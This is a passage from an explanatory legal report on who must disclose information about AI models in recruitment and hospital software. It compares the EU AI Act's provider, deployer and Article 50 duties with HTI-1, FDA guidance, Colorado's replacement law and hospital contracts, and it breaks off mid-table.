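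The modification threshold also does not determine who is the provider of the finished system. An employer that fine-tunes the model inside a recruitment tool will almost certainly use less than a third of the computing power used to train the original model, but it may still have substantially modified a high-risk system.

### A recruitment platform built on another company's language model

Punzi and colleagues studied a recruitment system built on another company's closed language model. In this example, a vendor first sells such a system in 2028, and an employer uses it to hire accountants.

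The vendor is the provider of a high-risk system. The developer gives it the Annex XII documentation and whatever else their written agreement specifies. The vendor tests the finished product, assesses its conformity and writes the instructions. The employer follows the instructions, checks a sample of rejected applications and reports problems to the vendor. The employer must also tell applicants that it is using the system.

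If the employer or another company departs from this arrangement, the provider's duties may move.

| What happens | Who has the provider's duties? | What can that organisation demand? |
|---|---|---|
| The employer uses the tool as instructed | Platform vendor | Annex XII documentation and a written agreement with the model developer |
| A staffing agency sells the tool under its own brand | The agency, unless the contract leaves the duties with the vendor | Documentation, known failures and technical access from the vendor |
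| The employer retrains the tool on its own past hiring decisions, which the vendor never planned for | Probably the employer | The same |
| The employer has a general office assistant score applicants | Probably the employer | The same from the assistant's vendor, unless that vendor has clearly ruled out high-risk uses |

The last case is likely to be the most common, since almost anybody with access to a chat assistant can paste in twenty applications and ask for the best five. It is also where the employer gets the least help from the law. The employer may have to assess the conformity of a system whose model it cannot inspect, while the assistant's vendor relies on a sentence in its terms. The employer might be able to claim the Annex XII documentation as a company that has integrated a model into a high-risk system, but this argument is untested, and the documentation would not include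 error rates for ranking accountants.

The Act does not specify how much use amounts to a change of purpose, which would trigger the provider's duties. An employer that writes standing instructions for the assistant and tells all its recruiters to use them has surely given it a new purpose. A manager who tries it once for recruitment, against company policy, probably has not.

### The hospital's four tools under EU law

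Whether the four hospital tools are high-risk depends mostly on medical device law. Software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, predicting or treating disease in individual patients. Under the EU's medical device regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally falls into class IIa or higher, and an outside organisation, called a notified body, must assess devices in these classes. An AI system that is a medical device requiring this assessment is high-risk.

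| Tool | Is it probably high-risk? | Who must give the hospital instructions under Article 13? |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis score | Yes, as a medical device that informs treatment | Record software company |
| Readmission score | Yes, if its maker intends it to guide patients' care; probably not if it only forecasts demand for beds | Whichever company markets it under its own name |
| Separately bought tool | Depends on its purpose | The company that markets it, exactly as if the record software company had supplied it |
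| Note summariser | Probably not, if it only condenses records | Nobody, unless the tool is high-risk |

The provider of the readmission score depends on whose brand it carries. If the record software company sells the score under its own brand, that company is the provider and must supply the instructions. If the score keeps its developer's brand, the developer is the provider and the record software company is a distributor. Under Article 24, the distributor must check that the developer's instructions accompany the system.

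The hospital could also change the roles by using a system for a new purpose. For example, it could buy a readmission score that the vendor offers only for forecasting bed demand, then use it to decide which patients get a publicly funded nurse visit after discharge. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services, including health care. A public hospital might therefore turn an ordinary system into a high-risk one and take on the vendor's duties. A private hospital that used the score to guide treatment might do the same through the product route.

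The AI Act ties the duty to disclose to the system's purpose, so the hospital has the same rights however it buys the tool. HTI-1, by contrast, required no disclosures for the separately bought tool because the record software company had not supplied it.

HTI-1 probably covered the note summariser, but the AI Act doesn't require any disclosure to the hospital if the summariser is neither a medical device nor in an Annex III area. Its classification could change if the vendor advertised it for spotting missed diagnoses, because that would be a medical purpose. A vendor that wants to avoid the high-risk rules therefore has a reason not to advertise a medical purpose, even if it knows doctors will use the summaries to treat patients.

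The summariser could also be high-risk as a safety component if the record software were a medical device. The Digital Omnibus clarified that a component counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used only for convenience, user assistance or efficiency do not count unless their failure would be dangerous. A vendor would describe a summariser as a convenience, but a hospital could answer that a summary that omits the patient's penicillin allergy endangers health, and the new wording seems to support the hospital.

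### Did the Digital Omnibus take medical devices out?

The Digital Omnibus kept medical devices under the Act's full high-risk rules, but it allows the Commission to relax some of those rules. Annex I of the Act divides EU product laws into two sections. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products under the laws in Section A. For products under the laws in Section B, most of these duties take effect only once legislators or the Commission write similar requirements into those laws. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B and left medical devices in Section A.

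A new paragraph in Article 2 lets the Commission limit specific duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where a product law in Section A gives equivalent or better protection. These articles include the duties on instructions for use and the rules on when roles change. The Commission must specify any limits by 2 August 2027, a year before the duties start for medical devices.

Some overlap exists because EU medical device law already requires manufacturers to supply instructions covering a device's purpose, performance and remaining risks. A hospital can use these instructions for its sepsis score today. But they were not designed for models that learn from data, and they may not cover how accuracy differs between patient groups or what could lower it over time. If the Commission treats them as equivalent to the Article 13 instructions without adding these points, hospitals could lose the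 most valuable part of that article. Deployers' duties in Article 26 lie outside the range, so a hospital would still have to monitor the score against whatever instructions it received.

The Omnibus did not amend the text of Article 13 or Article 26.

### When the duties start

Articles 13, 25 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, such as recruitment tools, and from 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk through the product route, such as medical devices. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) attributes the delay partly to late technical standards and to member states that had not yet set up the necessary authorities.

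If a vendor follows these standards, its system is legally presumed to comply. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still developing the rest. Vendors writing instructions now have no finished European standard for reporting accuracy, but Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has issued a *Transparency guideline* that goes through Article 13 item by item.

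The Commission's guidance is also incomplete. Its draft on classification came out in May 2026, and EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists further guidelines planned for 2026, including some on supply chain responsibilities and substantial modification. The Omnibus added deployers' duties under Article 26 to the subjects the Commission must cover. None of these guidelines is binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

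Some deployers will wait much longer than the new dates suggest. Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. The Omnibus confirms that the exemption also covers new copies of the same type and model. An employer that buys a recruitment tool in 2030 may have no right to instructions under Article 13 if the vendor first sold it in 2026 and has not significantly changed its design. Replacing the underlying language model would arguably be such a change, and few vendors are likely to keep the same model for four years. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 in any case.

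## What must the user or patient be told?

Users and patients are entitled to much less information than the companies and hospitals earlier in the chain. The law usually requires only a notice that AI is involved, and often requires no notice if a person checks the output first. None of the EU and state laws below requires anyone to tell a patient which model wrote a message.

### The four notices in Article 50

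Article 50 of the AI Act applies whether or not a system is high-risk. Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces its text, which sets out four duties.

| Duty | Who bears it | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Article 50(1): inform people that they are interacting with an AI system | Provider of the system | The fact is obvious in the circumstances |
| Article 50(2): mark generated audio, images, video and text so that software can detect their origin | Provider of the system | Standard editing; no substantial change to the input |
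| Article 50(3): inform people exposed to emotion recognition or to sorting by biometric data | Deployer | Lawful uses against crime |
| Article 50(4): disclose deepfakes, and AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | For text, human review plus someone with editorial responsibility; lighter rules for evident art and satire |

The other three duties also have exceptions for fighting crime. The record software company has the provider's duties for the hospital's note summariser. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), Article 50 does not explicitly apply to general-purpose models. The guidelines only encourage model developers to build in features that help vendors comply. Open-source systems are not exempt from Article 50.

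Article 50(1) covers direct exchanges, including a single question and answer. It clearly applies to a chatbot that answers patients' questions on a hospital website. An AI agent that phones patients to arrange appointments must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is calling. The notice must come no later than the start of the first interaction. One prominent notice is usually enough, but the European Commission expects reminders in riskier settings such as health advice. A sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is a vague label such as "assistant".

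No notice is necessary when it is obvious that the user is dealing with an AI, but under the guidelines this exception is narrow. It covers diagnostic support tools that only trained health professionals use, so a vendor need not tell doctors that such a tool is an AI. The vendor of a chatbot open to the general public cannot rely on the exception, because some users may be children or people with cognitive disabilities.

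Article 50(2) requires the vendor to embed a signal that software can read, such as a watermark or metadata, in AI-generated content and to give people exposed to the content a way to check for it. The vendor may use a marking method that the language model's developer built into the model, but it remains responsible if the method is inadequate. The European Commission treats a summary as new content that needs a mark, but does not treat a translation or a transcript that way.

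The guidelines exempt some internal business tools, but only if the output is strictly technical, a limited group of professionals sees it and nobody intends to share it outside. Their examples of technical output include "internal documentation processes", so a vendor could argue that the note summariser's summaries for ward staff qualify. That argument would be much weaker if the patient could open the summary online or the hospital sent it to a family doctor.

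Under the guidelines on Article 50(4), a realistic depiction of an invented person is a deepfake if that person could plausibly exist, so a hospital that posts an AI-generated video of a fictional nurse explaining an operation would probably have to label it. The hospital would also have to label an AI-written article about vaccination on its website, unless a knowledgeable person had checked the facts and someone held editorial responsibility. This duty covers published text, which does not include private correspondence with a patient.

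### Dates and enforcement

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, officially the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave vendors until 2 December 2026 to mark the output of systems already on the market by August. It did not delay the other three notices.

On 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before the duties began, the Commission published non-binding guidelines on how to comply. Six weeks earlier it had released a voluntary code on marking and labelling, announced in the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with Article 50(2) and (4), but it does not cover the notice that tells users they are interacting with an AI.

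National authorities do most of the enforcement, as the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains. The AI Office is responsible mainly when one company provides both the model and the system. The maximum fine is the same as for model developers, except that small companies face the lower of the two limits (a fixed sum or a share of turnover).

### Workers, job applicants and patients

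Two further notices apply only to high-risk systems, and the deployer is responsible for both. Under Article 26(7), an employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk system on them at work. A hospital that introduced a tool to evaluate nurses' performance would have to tell the nurses. It probably would not need to give this notice for the sepsis score, because nurses operate that tool and the score concerns patients.

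Article 26(11) requires deployers to inform people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. An employer must therefore tell job applicants about a ranking tool even if a recruiter makes every final decision. The notice only has to state that the applicant is subject to the system, so it can omit the error rates that the employer receives in the vendor's instructions for use.

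This duty covers only the systems listed in Annex III, such as recruitment tools. The sepsis score is high-risk because it is a medical device, so the AI Act does not require the hospital to tell patients about it. A patient would be entitled to notice if a public hospital used a high-risk system to decide who qualifies for publicly funded home nurse visits. Oddly, the Act entitles patients to more information about a decision on home visits than about a score that may affect treatment for a life-threatening condition. Medical law may require doctors to explain treatment, but that general duty does not clearly cover the software behind it.

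Both notices start with the rest of Article 26, which for recruitment tools means 2 December 2027.

### The right to an explanation

Article 86 is the only one of these provisions that lets a person ask why a decision went against them. According to European Commission's *Article 86*, the right exists if:

- the deployer took the decision on the basis of output from an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure;
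- the decision has legal effects or affects the person similarly significantly;
- the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights; and
- no other EU law already gives them the same right.

The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. An employer might write that the tool ranked an applicant 61st out of 80, mainly because it found no experience with accounting software, and that the recruiter read only the first 20 applications. The applicant can then point out that the experience was on page two. But the employer can write this explanation only if the product shows what affected the score. The vendor has to describe the product's ability to show this only "where applicable".

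AlgoSoc argues that the right may have limited practical effect because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already provides an equivalent one. The two rights partly overlap, but the GDPR's rules focus on decisions made solely by automated means. Article 86 also covers decisions made by a recruiter after reading the ranking, which are probably more common in hiring.

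The starting date for the right to an explanation is less clear than for the notices. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended timetable, which postpones only part of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. However, the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not start until 2 December 2027, and until then there is arguably no high-risk system a person could demand an explanation about.

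The exemption for older high-risk systems may also leave an applicant rejected by a private employer with no right to a notice or an explanation, if the vendor first sold the tool before the rules began to apply and has not significantly changed its design since. The exemption does not affect Article 50.

### State laws in the United States

California and Texas put the duty to disclose on whoever delivers the care. California's Assembly Bill 3030, which took effect on 1 January 2025, applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' practices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about clinical information. The message must include a disclaimer that generative AI produced it and explain how to reach a human. The disclaimer must appear at the beginning of a letter or email and stay visible throughout an online chat. The law does not cover messages about appointments or bills.

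A message needs no disclaimer if a licensed or certified health care professional reads and reviews it. This exempts many messages, since hospitals often want a clinician to check drafts anyway.

Texas passed two relevant laws in 2025. One of them, Senate Bill 1188, took effect on 1 September 2025 and lets health care practitioners use AI for diagnostic purposes, including treatment recommendations, if they review the records it creates. They must also disclose this use to their patients, and reviewing the records does not exempt them.

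House Bill 149, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. If an AI system is used in relation to a health care service or treatment, whoever provides the care must disclose it by the date they first provide that care, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. But the health care clause refers back to a disclosure that government agencies owe to people interacting with an AI, so a private hospital might argue that the clause does not cover it, or that its patients never interact with the system.

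An advantage of the European approach is that a vendor can build one notice into its product for every hospital. However, the hospital can better judge whether a clinician actually read a message. A vendor that offers both reviewed and automatic replies would be wise to have its software add the notice to every unreviewed message.

### A reply drafted by a language model

Suppose a patient asks through the hospital's website whether new blood pressure tablets could be causing dizziness, and a language model inside the record software drafts a reply. A licensed nurse might check the draft, change a sentence and send it, or the software might send it automatically.

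| Law | A nurse reviews and sends the reply | The software sends the reply |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(1) | No notice | Record software company must build in a notice |
| EU, Article 50(2) | Record software company must mark the generated text | The same |
| EU, Article 50(4) | No label, because the message is private | The same |
| California, AB 3030 | No notice | Hospital must add a disclaimer and say how to reach a human |
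| Texas, SB 1188 | Practitioner must disclose the AI if its use counts as diagnostic, for example because it recommends a change of treatment | The same, and sending treatment advice unreviewed would be hard to reconcile with the duty to review |
| Texas, HB 149 | Hospital arguably must disclose its use of AI by the first treatment | The same, with a stronger case that the patient is interacting with an AI |

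Articles 26(11) and 86 do not apply in either version, because the drafting tool is not an Annex III system. Under the Act, a patient in the EU who receives the nurse's reply will therefore see no sign that AI was used. The text should still carry a hidden mark, because Article 50(2) has no exception for human review, but the patient would have to suspect AI use and run a detection tool to find it. The vendor would not need to mark the text if the nurse had written the reply and the model had only corrected the grammar.

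The exceptions for human review are reasonable if the reviewer actually checks the output. A nurse who checks the advice takes responsibility for it, and a label might lead the patient to distrust sound advice. But a nurse with 60 drafts to approve may only skim them, and the patient cannot tell. The European Commission says that the mere possibility of review does not remove the duty to disclose, and that a person must have "properly reviewed" the output and sent it. For published text, it also requires at least a check of the facts. The same requirement would make sense for medical messages, although its guidelines do not explicitly include it.

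### Should the notice name the model?

Neither version of the message has to name the language model or its developer. California's disclaimer only has to indicate that generative AI produced the text. Under the EU guidelines, "this system uses LLMs" (large language models) is not enough on its own, because it does not explain what the system does or tell the patient that they are dealing with something artificial. The hidden mark also concerns how the content was made, not who made it.

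The best argument for naming the model is that people could then connect a message to other information about the model. A patient who received dangerous advice, or more likely the patient's lawyer or a journalist, could look up the developer's published tests and the model's known failures. If two hospitals with different record software reported the same mistake about drug doses, the name and version would show whether both products used the same model. Without those details, each hospital might treat the mistake as a local problem.

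A patient may also want to know which company receives their medical questions. The GDPR gives people a right to information about who receives their data, but a privacy notice may list only categories of recipients, such as "IT suppliers".

The argument against naming the model's developer is that patients need information about the finished product. The record software vendor's instructions and filters affect what the model writes too, so a famous name could make patients trust a badly built product or worry about a good one. The vendor may switch models every few months or send different questions to different models. A longer notice is also easier to ignore, a problem the European Commission calls "banner blindness".

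This reply is a convincing reason to leave the supplier's name out of the notice at the top of the message. Someone worried about dizziness benefits more from reading that software wrote the answer, that no nurse has checked it, and which number to call. But the reply is a weak reason to withhold the name from a patient who asks, since one line on a linked page would not distract anyone else. Trade secrecy is also a weak objection, because a supplier's name reveals little about how a product works.

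A hospital may not be able to tell a patient which model drafted a reply last March. HTI-1 did not require vendors to tell hospitals which underlying model they used, and neither do the EU's rules on instructions for use. The hospital would need the vendor to record the model and version for each message and to share that record.

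## Which other US laws and contracts require disclosure to deployers?

Once the source attribute requirements end on 28 December 2026, no federal rule will give American hospitals a general right to information about the models in the software they buy. Anti-discrimination law requires hospitals to look for certain risks, and FDA policy gives some vendors a reason to explain their tools. From January 2027, Colorado will require developers to document tools that influence important decisions, but it exempts most of health care. For most clinical tools, what a hospital learns will depend on its contract with the vendor.

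### A duty to ask, but no right to an answer

Section 1557 of the 2010 Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which includes nearly every hospital. A 2024 regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", meaning anything a hospital uses to support clinical decisions, from a machine learning model to a paper flowchart. Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of these tools use inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one that does.

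These duties fall on the hospital, and a software company has none under the regulation unless it receives federal health funding itself. If the hospital asks whether its readmission score uses age or race, and the record software company replies that the list of inputs is confidential, the regulation gives the hospital no way to compel an answer. Asking may already count as a reasonable effort, particularly for a small hospital, so the hospital could comply with the law without anyone there knowing what goes into the score. HTI-1 filled much of this gap, because a hospital could answer most of the Section 1557 question by reading the vendor's entry on a tool's inputs.

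The duty to look for risky inputs is also narrower than the ban on discrimination. The cost-predicting algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race as an input, so a hospital searching for tools that use race would have missed it, but relying on the algorithm might still have violated the ban. To find such a problem, a hospital needs to know what a tool predicts and how its errors differ between groups.

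The regulation does give hospitals a good argument in negotiations. They can tell vendors that they need the list of inputs to comply with federal law, and a vendor that gets the same request from hundreds of customers can answer them all with one document.

### What the FDA expects from software it does not regulate as a device

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosis or treatment. A 2016 statute exempts decision support software for health professionals if it meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains these criteria. The agency issued this guidance on 29 January, replacing a version from three weeks earlier.

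To be exempt, software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines, and support a professional's judgement without replacing it. It must also let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

That last criterion, known as Criterion 4, gives vendors a reason to disclose. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling include:

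- the tool's purpose, intended users and intended patients;
- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them and how good the data must be;
- a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies, so that a clinician can judge whether the tool suits their own patients;
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected data.

Much of this overlaps with the source attributes, which describe a tool in general, but the last item adds information about the individual patient. For example, a warning that a patient's kidney results are missing helps a doctor decide whether to trust that patient's score. FDA also advises vendors to put the information that matters most to the decision first, which could make the disclosure easier to use than a list of 31 items.

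Still, this guidance is a weak substitute for HTI-1. It is not binding, and a vendor may use another approach if clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation. Vendors generally decide for themselves whether their software is exempt. A vendor that explains too little risks losing the exemption, but the hospital has no right to demand the missing information. The guidance is also written with clinicians in mind rather than purchasing committees.

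The FDA says software for urgent decisions cannot meet Criterion 4 because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check its reasoning. People also tend to rely too much on automated suggestions when they are in a hurry. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that earlier guidance put this limit under a different criterion and that the FDA still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

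A sepsis score that prompts immediate treatment is therefore probably a device. The FDA gives the similar example of software that uses near real-time measurements to predict deaths in hospital and guide urgent care. The hospital can get some information from the labelling that the FDA requires of device makers, and from the summaries the agency publishes for many of the devices it clears. A readmission score used to plan a patient's discharge may well be exempt, which would give its vendor a reason to explain it.

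The note summariser fits the test less well. The guidance lists "patient data reports and summaries" among the functions that can be exempt. A doctor can check a summary by reading the full record, but that removes most of the summary's benefit. The vendor could link each statement to its source note, which would help the doctor spot invented facts but not omissions, such as an allergy the model left out.

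### A confidential file on each language model

On 18 August 2026 the FDA released a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper does not change or propose any policy, and that comments were due by 19 October. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, so the FDA is considering rules for future products.

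According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA is asking whether developers of language models could voluntarily give it a confidential file on each model, since a company that builds a device on a model may know little about that model. With the developer's permission, the device maker could then refer to the file in its own application without seeing its contents.

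The file could cover the origins of the training data, known limitations and failures, results on health care tests, performance for different groups, and commitments about updates. A hospital would want nearly all of this, but only the FDA would receive it. EU law similarly gives authorities more information than it gives vendors. The hospital could benefit indirectly if an FDA reviewer noticed a weakness that the device maker could not have found. But a developer could decline to take part, and the file would not help with a note summariser that is not a medical device.

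According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA also asks in the paper whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This may be sensible for products that change often, but it would make hospitals more dependent on information they receive after buying. The FDA also asks how to divide the monitoring among manufacturers, hospitals and others. The American Hospital Association has warned the agency that small and rural hospitals may lack the staff and technical resources to manage complex AI, as 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports.

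### Colorado's first law never took effect

Colorado passed Senate Bill 24-205, the first broad state law on AI, in May 2024. It would have required developers of high-risk systems to give deployers technical documentation on intended uses, testing, data governance and risks, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). High-risk systems were those that played a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and medical care.

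No developer ever had to comply with Colorado's original law. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* explains that the state postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed Senate Bill 26-189, which repealed it and replaced it with a narrower law that starts on 1 January 2027. As of early December 2026, Colorado therefore has no such disclosure duty in force.

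Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) reports that Colorado dropped several requirements from its first AI law. That law would have required deployers to assess the impact of their systems every year and developers to supply detailed information for those assessments. It would also have imposed a general duty to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination.

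### What developers must provide from January 2027

The new law covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences a "consequential decision" in areas such as employment, lending, insurance and health care. A tool can qualify even if a person makes the final decision. For example, a tool that ranks job applicants for a recruiter qualifies because the ranking affects who gets an interview.

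Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a developer must make available to each deployer:

- the tool's intended uses and known harmful or inappropriate uses;
- the categories of data used to train it, as far as the developer knows them;
- known limitations and risks, and circumstances in which nobody should use it;
- instructions for using and monitoring it and for reviewing its output;
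- information the deployer needs for its own notices to the people affected.

The law doesn't require developers to disclose error rates or results for particular groups. They only have to disclose the limitations they know about, so a developer that has done little testing will have few to report. An employer will probably learn less from this documentation than from the instructions for use that the EU will require for the same product.

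Colorado's rule on changes is better than HTI-1's, which required vendors to describe how often they updated a tool but not to notify customers when they did. In Colorado, the developer must notify each deployer, within a reasonable time, of any update likely to materially affect the tool's output or performance. Posting release notes online is not enough unless the developer also tells each deployer about them directly. However, "within a reasonable time" may allow the notice to arrive after the update.

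Developers can protect trade secrets, but if they withhold information that a deployer needs for its notices, they must tell the deployer they are doing so. The deployer then at least knows what further information to ask for.

The definition of "developer" includes companies that sell or license a covered tool, and companies that make a component intended for one. A platform vendor that resells another firm's recruitment tool is therefore a developer. But the duty to provide documentation applies to tools "developed by the developer", and a reseller might argue that this excludes products it only sells.

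The law also exempts a company whose component is used in a covered tool without the company's actual knowledge, an exemption that will often cover the developer of a general language model. The documentation duty is owed only to deployers. The model's developer does not have to inform the company building the recruitment tool, so that company gets no equivalent of the EU's Annex XII.

If the decision goes against a job applicant, the employer must explain the tool's role within 30 days and tell the applicant how to request more information. On request, the applicant can learn the tool's name, version and developer, to the extent that the employer has received these details. The tool named may be the recruitment product and not the language model inside it, but this is still more than a rejected applicant will get under EU law.

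Only the state attorney general can enforce these duties, so an employer that gets poor documentation cannot sue the developer under this law. The attorney general must normally give the developer 60 days to correct a violation that can be corrected. In its letter *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reports that the state plans to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber objects that this promise does not bind the state, and wants at least 12 months between the final rules and the start of the duties.

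The law also voids contract clauses that protect a party from liability for its own part in illegal discrimination through these tools, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*. For example, a recruitment software company could not use its standard terms to make an employer pay for discrimination that the software company caused.

California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's law. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) finds that California has a higher threshold for coverage, because its rules apply only if the technology substantially replaces human decision-making. They also leave out many smaller businesses, whereas Colorado's law applies to organisations of every size, including nonprofits.

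### Most clinical tools are exempt

Hospitals gain little from Colorado's law. Ropes & Gray explain that it exempts organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, from many developer and deployer duties. The exemption extends to their "business associates", companies that handle patient data for them. A medical record software company normally counts as a business associate, so it probably won't have to document its sepsis or readmission score for a Colorado hospital. The law also exempts medical devices that the FDA oversees.

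The hospital must give patients a general notice about its use of advanced technologies and explain the part they play in decisions about financial assistance, such as discounted care. Neither duty gives the hospital any information about the model.

The note summariser would probably fall outside Colorado's law anyway. The law excludes the use of a tool to summarise information for human review if the tool does not produce a score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision.

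The exemption for health care does not cover employment decisions. A Colorado hospital that uses software to rank applicants for nursing jobs will therefore be entitled to be told the software's known limitations and notified of updates, but it will have no such right for software that helps nurses treat patients.

### Federal pressure on state laws

In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that criticised state AI laws as a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and cited Colorado's first law as an example. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the federal government can challenge one in court. According to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act*, Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops language models, sued over the first law, the Justice Department intervened, and a court issued an injunction against it. Ropes & Gray attribute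 the law's repeal partly to federal scrutiny and partly to the governor's doubts about it.

In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's pending case might delay the replacement, but it is still due to start on time, as Zweifel-Keegan wrote on 20 November. An employer that wants this documentation for several years would be wise to write the same requirements into its contract, in case the law does not last.

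### Voluntary cards and guidance

The Coalition for Health AI, whose survey California cited in the repeal debate, publishes a free model card for health care tools. A vendor fills in the developer's name, intended uses, warnings, known biases, facts about the data, and measures of usefulness, fairness and safety. Unlike HTI-1's list, the card has a field for any general-purpose model inside the product, such as the language model in the note summariser.

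The card is voluntary, and the vendor chooses which results to report. The Coalition designed it to fit with HTI-1, so a vendor could use much of the same work for both. The repeal removes that incentive, but vendors that have already written their source attributes can transfer most of them to the card with little extra work.

The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. It advises hospitals to set up a governance structure, assess tools for risk and bias, monitor the tools' quality once they are in use, and report safety problems confidentially. It also encourages hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool and what its limitations are.

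The guidance is voluntary and directed at hospitals, so it gives them no right to a vendor's answers. But hospitals have reason to take the Joint Commission's advice seriously, because Medicare accepts its accreditation as evidence that a hospital meets Medicare's conditions. If the Joint Commission made such questions part of accreditation, vendors would have to answer them or risk losing customers. That might work better than a federal rule limited to certified software, because a hospital would have to ask about all four tools, however it obtained them.

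### Usage policies that pass down the chain

A developer of a large language model normally publishes a usage policy and requires companies that build on the model to accept it. The platform vendor must then impose the relevant restrictions on its own customers. A hospital using the platform can therefore be bound by the developer's rules without having a contract with the developer, often through a link in the vendor's terms.

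Deployers can infer some of a model's limits from these policies. A developer that forbids medical advice without professional review presumably does not trust the model to give such advice alone. But the policies only list forbidden uses and don't include how often the model fails at permitted ones.

A vendor's policy can also leave out hospital tools. The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in September 2025 required a qualified professional to review health care advice and required companies to tell consumers that they were using AI. These requirements applied to consumer products, not to tools that one business supplies to another. They would have covered a chatbot for patients, but probably not a summariser for doctors.

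A usage policy can reduce what a supplier tells a deployer. Colorado's law excludes chatbots and similar tools if nobody markets or configures them for consequential decisions and a usage policy forbids such use. ZwillGen expects most general-purpose chatbots to fall outside the law for this reason. A deployer that uses such a tool for consequential decisions despite the ban may get no documentation from the supplier, as under the EU's rules on changes of purpose.

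### What can a small hospital obtain?

| Arrangement | Who must follow it? | Who uses it? | What does a small hospital get? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement clauses | Whoever signs the contract | Mainly buyers with lawyers and bargaining power | Often only the vendor's standard terms |
| Coalition for Health AI's model card | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | Vendors that choose to complete it | A free form to send to the vendor |
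| Joint Commission guidance | Nobody | Hospitals that choose to follow it | Questions to ask, and a respected source to cite |
| Model developers' usage policies | The platform vendor, and customers to whom it passes the terms | Vendors that build on commercial language models | A list of forbidden uses |

Large buyers can obtain much more. In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to obtain certain documents when they buy large language models, including usage policies and model, system or data cards. The federal government runs its own hospitals for veterans, so some vendors of clinical software will have to prepare these documents, and a small hospital can ask them for a copy.

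A small hospital can also ask for a clause that entitles it to any description of the model that the vendor gives another customer. This takes the vendor almost no extra work, and the small hospital benefits from what larger ones negotiate. Buying through a group of hospitals has a similar effect, because the group can employ one specialist to draft the terms.

A hospital in the middle of a five-year contract has little leverage over the vendor until renewal. But it can save the existing source attributes before the duty to provide them ends, then ask the vendor to attach them to the new contract. A vendor that refused would have to explain why it no longer stood by its earlier statements.

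### Clauses for the readmission score and the note summariser

For both tools, the hospital's only contract is with the record software company, so it needs that company to promise to provide specified information and to require its supplier to provide the rest. EU law will require an agreement between vendor and supplier for high-risk systems, but US law leaves this to the companies. Hall Render advise organisations that depend on another company's language model to seek terms on transparency, versions, audits, notice of updates and incident response.

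The following clauses would replace the most useful of the lost attributes and fill some gaps in HTI-1.

| Subject | Readmission score | Note summariser |
|---|---|---|
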